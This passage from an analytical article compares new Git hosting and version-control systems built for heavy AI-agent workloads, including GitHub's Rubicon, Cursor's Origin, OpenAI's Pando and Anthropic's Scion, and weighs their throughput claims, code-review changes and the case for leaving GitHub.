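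Celenza introduced the new storage on 6 October, promising up to 35 times the write throughput of the old system. That figure comes from internal testing, according to Smith (2026) in *Developer Weekly Briefing*. In another published result, one repository accepted 7,200 pushes a second from 5,000 simultaneous agents. If both figures describe the same test, the old system managed about 200 pushes a second. That would be more than 40 times the rate Entire measured on GitHub, and another sign that Entire hit a rate limit.

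Throughput is the number of pushes a repository can take at once, so a single push won't necessarily finish 35 times sooner.

Rubicon is in a limited private preview, and GitHub plans a broader rollout in early 2027. Until then, most teams will notice only the move to Azure and the narrower locks.

### Cursor's Origin

Cursor announced its Git host, Origin, in June 2026. By August it was in early beta on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans. InfoQ's *Cursor Releases Origin as an Agent-Native Alternative to GitHub* (2026) describes it as part of the editor, in a new Codebase tab, and aimed at teams that already work in Cursor. Those teams can get their editor, agents and host from one supplier, which is convenient but gives them more to replace if they leave Cursor. Entire works with agents from many companies, so it may suit a team whose developers use different agents.

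Origin runs on a storage system called Continuity. In *Git at any scale*, Martí explains that Cursor keeps the permanent record of each repository as a log in S3, Amazon's cloud storage, with one entry per push. The server that receives a push uploads the packfile, then adds the entry to an index file. Cursor doesn't confirm the push until both are in S3. The full repositories on Cursor's own servers are only working copies, and if one disappears, another server can rebuild it from the log.

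Before a server answers a read, it checks with S3 that its copy is current and updates the copy if it isn't. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds on average. Martí considers this essential because Git works badly when servers have different versions of a repository. If a hundred CI machines fetch a new commit and three of them can't find it, the test run fails for a reason unrelated to the code. Entire doesn't seem to have made a comparable promise about its regional copies.

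Continuity also adjusts the number of copies of a repository to demand. A large repository can have hundreds, while a small one that an agent created and no longer uses needs none until somebody requests it. Spokes has to keep several copies of every repository, even an unused one.

The index file limits how quickly a repository can accept pushes, because every push has to go through it in order. Cursor combines some updates to save time, but Continuity can still sustain only about 120 pushes a second to one repository on standard S3 storage, and a little over 300 on a faster version. At that point the slowest step becomes compaction, in which Git merges the many small packfiles that pushes create.

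GitHub's first prototype for Rubicon also used a log with a single index file, and Nesbitt reports that it stalled at several hundred writes a second. GitHub then spread the index over several files, which allowed more writes, but each read had to check every file. The limit probably comes from the design and not from poor engineering, since GitHub and Cursor reached similar limits with similar designs. GitHub avoided it by building a separate service for branches, which it now has to operate, while Cursor accepted the limit and has less to maintain.

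Cursor's approach is also easy to copy. Tobi Lutke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, was frustrated with his company's Git system when he read Martí's essay, and he wrote an open-source version over a weekend. Building a service that companies trust with their code takes much more work, but if one person can reproduce the main idea in a weekend, fast storage alone won't protect Cursor or Entire from competitors for long.

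### The argument over distributed hosting

Martí writes that Git's distributed nature is "more of a hindrance than an advantage". Torvalds designed Git for Linux, whose many maintainers work separately. Most other projects and nearly all companies rely on a central host, and benefit from the distributed design mainly when they work offline or delay a push. The design burdens the host, whose servers have to store and exchange data in a format that suits a laptop.

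Dohmke starts from the same history and concludes that hosting should become distributed again. In July, Entire offered to let developers host repositories around the world "instead of on a single central provider".

The two men disagree less than this suggests, because Martí is writing about how teams work, while Entire has so far mostly changed where copies of a repository are stored. Cursor and Entire both keep many copies under one company's control, which is central hosting by Martí's standard.

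A more practical difference is how the two systems handle distance. Continuity's check is quick when the server and the log are close together, but it would take around a fifth of a second on every read if the server were in Sydney and the log in Ohio. Entire can put a full copy in Sydney, but a server there has to contact Ohio to confirm that its copy is current. Skipping this step makes the read faster but may give the agent old code, and neither company can avoid this choice by adding machines.

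Martí's description fits the way most teams work today. Dohmke has promised that other organisations will be able to run parts of Entire's network. His case would be stronger if they already could, because a repository could then survive the failure of the company that hosts it.

### Pando and Scion

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep most of their code in a monorepo, one very large repository for the whole company. Both found this year that their agents had overwhelmed these repositories, but OpenAI kept Git while Anthropic replaced it.

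OpenAI (2026) calls its system Pando. Developers and agents still use ordinary Git commands, and only the server has changed. As in Rubicon, packfiles go into cloud storage, and pushes wait for one another only when they update the same branch. However, someone who reads several branches at once may see them as they were at slightly different times. That rarely matters to an agent working on one branch, but it could cause problems for a tool that compares many.

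Pando also saves work on downloads. A typical Git server assembles a new packfile for each client that fetches code. Pando stores the packfiles from earlier pushes and sends each client a list of the ones it needs, which the client downloads from a nearby cache. Nesbitt reports that the cache already has the right file more than 99 percent of the time, and that the typical push has become almost five times faster.

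According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), one engineer designed Pando and a team of Codex agents wrote it. It went from design to production in ten weeks and has carried live traffic since April. OpenAI hasn't released Pando, but it has published its improvements to the Git client and is contributing them to the Git project.

Scion is Anthropic's new version control program. Its server does much of what Git does on a laptop, such as searching the history, and sends each machine only the files it requests, so developers have to be online to use it. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) compares it to Subversion, a centralised program that many teams used before Git. A team of seven built Scion, and the migration took five months.

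The reason Anthropic (2026) gives is a rise in merges from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The second number appears to be a record rather than an average, because Willison describes Anthropic's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th.

Reads create much more load than merges. Anthropic's CI machines check out the code about 25 million times a day, and a compressed copy of the current files is over 25 GB. Downloading all of it for every checkout would transfer more than 600 petabytes a day. Anthropic reports that Scion uses one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the Git mirrors it replaced.

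Some specialists found this less impressive than it sounds. *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* traces much of Scion's design to older systems, especially Mononoke, the server Meta built for its code. Its pseudonymous author, typesanitizer, works on source control at Databricks, a data company with a large monorepo of its own. Anthropic added more credit to its post after another critic made the same complaint.

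typesanitizer also asks why Anthropic ever needed several hundred Git mirrors, when Databricks supplies its CI with fewer than ten. Anthropic's history is at least twice as large, and its agents may be busier, so the comparison isn't exact. But if Anthropic ran its old mirrors badly, the 200-fold saving partly measures that.

Most companies couldn't follow Anthropic. Anthropic controls every machine that uses its monorepo, so it can require everyone to switch programs. A public host has to work with the tools its customers already use, and nearly all of those support Git. Entire, GitHub and Cursor have all kept Git.

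### Enroute and DeltaDB

Enroute, like Rubicon, stores packfiles in cloud storage and tracks branches in a separate log with several copies. Its makers criticise systems like Continuity for sending every push to a repository through one server and keeping full copies on disk. They report that Enroute handled more than 7,600 pushes a second to a single repository. In their test on the Linux source code, shallow clones were more than twice as fast as with ordinary Git, but full clones, which include the whole history, were about 17 percent slower.

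DeltaDB, from the team behind the code editor Zed, is closer to Entire's session storage than to its servers. Git records only what a developer or agent commits, so it loses anything an agent writes and then deletes between commits. DeltaDB records every edit in an agent's conversation as it happens. When the agent commits, DeltaDB links the commit to that record, much as Entire links a commit to a checkpoint.

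It also handles some of the coordination that Dohmke planned for Entire in February and hasn't yet delivered. An agent can split a job among several others, each working on its own line of edits, and then combine their work without making a Git commit. The drawback is that the team has to store a second history and keep it in sync with Git's.

### Why the speed figures don't make a ranking

All of the figures below come from the builders' own tests. Some of the rates per second are conversions from minutes or hours.

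| System | Per second | What the test measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | 5 | Commits from 100 simultaneous users |
| Continuity, standard storage | 120 | Pushes to Cursor's monorepo, with compaction and copying |
| Continuity, faster storage | Over 300 | The same |
| Corigin | About 1,300 | Rickard's own test, published as an hourly figure |
| Rubicon | 7,200 | Pushes to one repository by 5,000 agents |
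| Enroute, October | Over 7,600 | Pushes to one repository |
| Enroute, November | Up to 24,000 | Pushes spread over 300,000 repositories |

Diversion and Cursor both advertise a figure of 300, but Diversion's is commits per minute and Cursor's is pushes per second. Rickard's title refers to commits. One push can contain many commits, so a buyer would have to find out what each test counted before comparing any two of these systems.

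Test results also depend on the repository. Cursor used its real monorepo and included compacting the data and copying it to other servers. A test with tiny files in an empty repository is much easier, particularly if it ends before the server has to compact anything. The number of branches also changes the result, as it would have in Entire's July test.

The push rates reported for Cursor's service vary widely with test conditions. Cursor earlier publicly claimed 81,000 pushes an hour, or 22.5 a second. Entire later measured 65 a second, and Martí gives figures of 120 and over 300. The highest figure is more than 13 times the lowest, so a gap of that size between two companies could easily be due to the tests.

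A good result for one repository may not carry over to many. Enroute's earlier design gave each repository its own group of servers, which regularly confirmed they were working and elected a new leader if the current one stopped doing so. With 2,048 agents writing to 100,000 repositories, so many confirmations arrived late that the system held thousands of unnecessary elections. The slowest one percent of pushes took at least 83 seconds, according to Nesbitt. Enroute then moved the elections to one central log and reached 24,000 pushes a second. Spread over 300,000 repositories, that averages one push per repository every 12.5 seconds. This result is useful to a host with many small customers, but it is weak evidence of how a single busy repository would perform.

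Even Anthropic may not need the highest of these push rates. On its busiest recorded day, it merged about one change every three seconds. If agents pushed a hundred times for each merge, the average would be about 35 pushes a second, which Continuity could handle on its slower storage. Bursts would go higher, but a company with Anthropic's workload would probably gain more from faster reads than from faster pushes.

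### What has changed in review

GitHub has kept the pull request and added AI features around it. Rubicon won't change this, because it affects how GitHub stores changes, not how people decide whether to merge them.

More storage could even make the review problem worse. Anthropic found that each time it removed a bottleneck, its developers and agents produced more code, and it calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite". Smith quotes Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, who calls the checking that builds up when agents commit faster than anyone can confirm their work "verification debt". After the upgrade, pushes that now wait on GitHub's servers might wait for a reviewer instead, or never be reviewed.

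Anthropic did replace the pull request, with a review tool called Antique that it built along with Scion. According to Willison's description of the chart, Antique reviews first appeared in late May, outnumbered pull requests by mid-June and had almost completely replaced them by mid-July. This is good evidence for Dohmke's claim that a large group of developers can give up the pull request. But Anthropic could require its staff to switch, and its post, which concentrates on Scion, doesn't show whether reviewers catch more defects with Antique or simply approve changes faster.

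Gerrit, an older review system that Android's developers use, made a much smaller change in November. According to Nesbitt, version 3.15 can mark comments and votes as AI-generated with an icon. Nobody can use the AI review permission until an administrator grants it. The labels don't save reviewers any reading, but they make an AI's approval harder to mistake for a colleague's. Other review systems could easily copy them, and teams that keep records of who approved a change would benefit.

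Trails is therefore the more distinctive part of Entire's product. Several companies already use or are building faster storage, and some of their designs are public. Much less has been published about how a team should approve thousands of agent-written changes.

### Staying on GitHub or leaving

Besides the shared community that Maganti describes, GitHub has the advantage that developer tool companies usually support it first. Smaller hosts accept this and imitate GitHub. Pushin, an invite-only forge in the EU, copied GitHub's API for publishing releases so existing tools would work without changes.

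A new Git host creates work for toolmakers. Daniel Roe's `forges`, a library that lets one program work with many Git hosts, needs a separate adapter for each host, and each adapter covers only some functions. In early November, the number of verified functions listed for Cursor's Origin rose from 13 to 35. Cursor may have added features, or Roe may have tested more of them. A team that depends on a particular tool has to check whether it works with a new host and does everything the team needs there.

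The main reasons to leave GitHub are its reliability and limits. GitHub had eight incidents in October that degraded its services, three more than in August. A team that loses a day of its agents' work in each incident may reasonably decide to leave. Other teams hit GitHub's push limits, want their code stored in a particular country, or prefer Trails to pull requests.

Some of these problems can be solved without leaving GitHub. Datadog, whose chief executive is an investor in Entire, built its own mirror to supply code to its CI machines. Adding servers to its previous mirror hadn't helped because each new server also had to receive every write. Cloning directly from GitHub had run into rate limits. Databricks serves its CI from mirrors that it refreshes every two hours. Both companies have engineers who can build such a system, but a smaller team could get much the same thing by mirroring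 its repository on Entire and leaving the original on GitHub.

A private team has less to lose by moving than an open-source project, but it can also wait without much harm. If Rubicon arrives in early 2027 and performs as it did in GitHub's tests, speed will no longer be a good reason for most teams to move. If the rollout slips or the outages continue, the case for moving to Entire will get stronger even if Entire's product doesn't change.

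### Entire's reception so far

By early December, Entire's forge had been open to everyone for less than six weeks, hardly enough time for a careful team to finish a trial. The coverage by Kelly, Nesbitt and Cornelißen is mostly descriptive. Nesbitt summarises Trails and repeats the company's speed claims, naming the benchmark behind them, but doesn't judge the feature or the claims. Cornelißen comes closer to a verdict, cautiously advising readers to start with an unimportant repository and watch the costs.

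Roe's library added support for Entire in early November, within about two weeks of Entire's launch. This is a small sign of interest from an independent developer, but it doesn't show that anyone uses Entire for important work. The same release, which brought the number of supported hosts to 14, also added GitBucket, a much less prominent host.

The names of paying customers and the number of repositories whose original is on Entire would be better evidence than mirrors, which a developer can create in minutes and forget about. The free credit for the review agents expires after 90 days, so the first accounts from the October launch will lose theirs in late January. How many teams then pay to keep running reviews on every push will show how useful they find the reviews.
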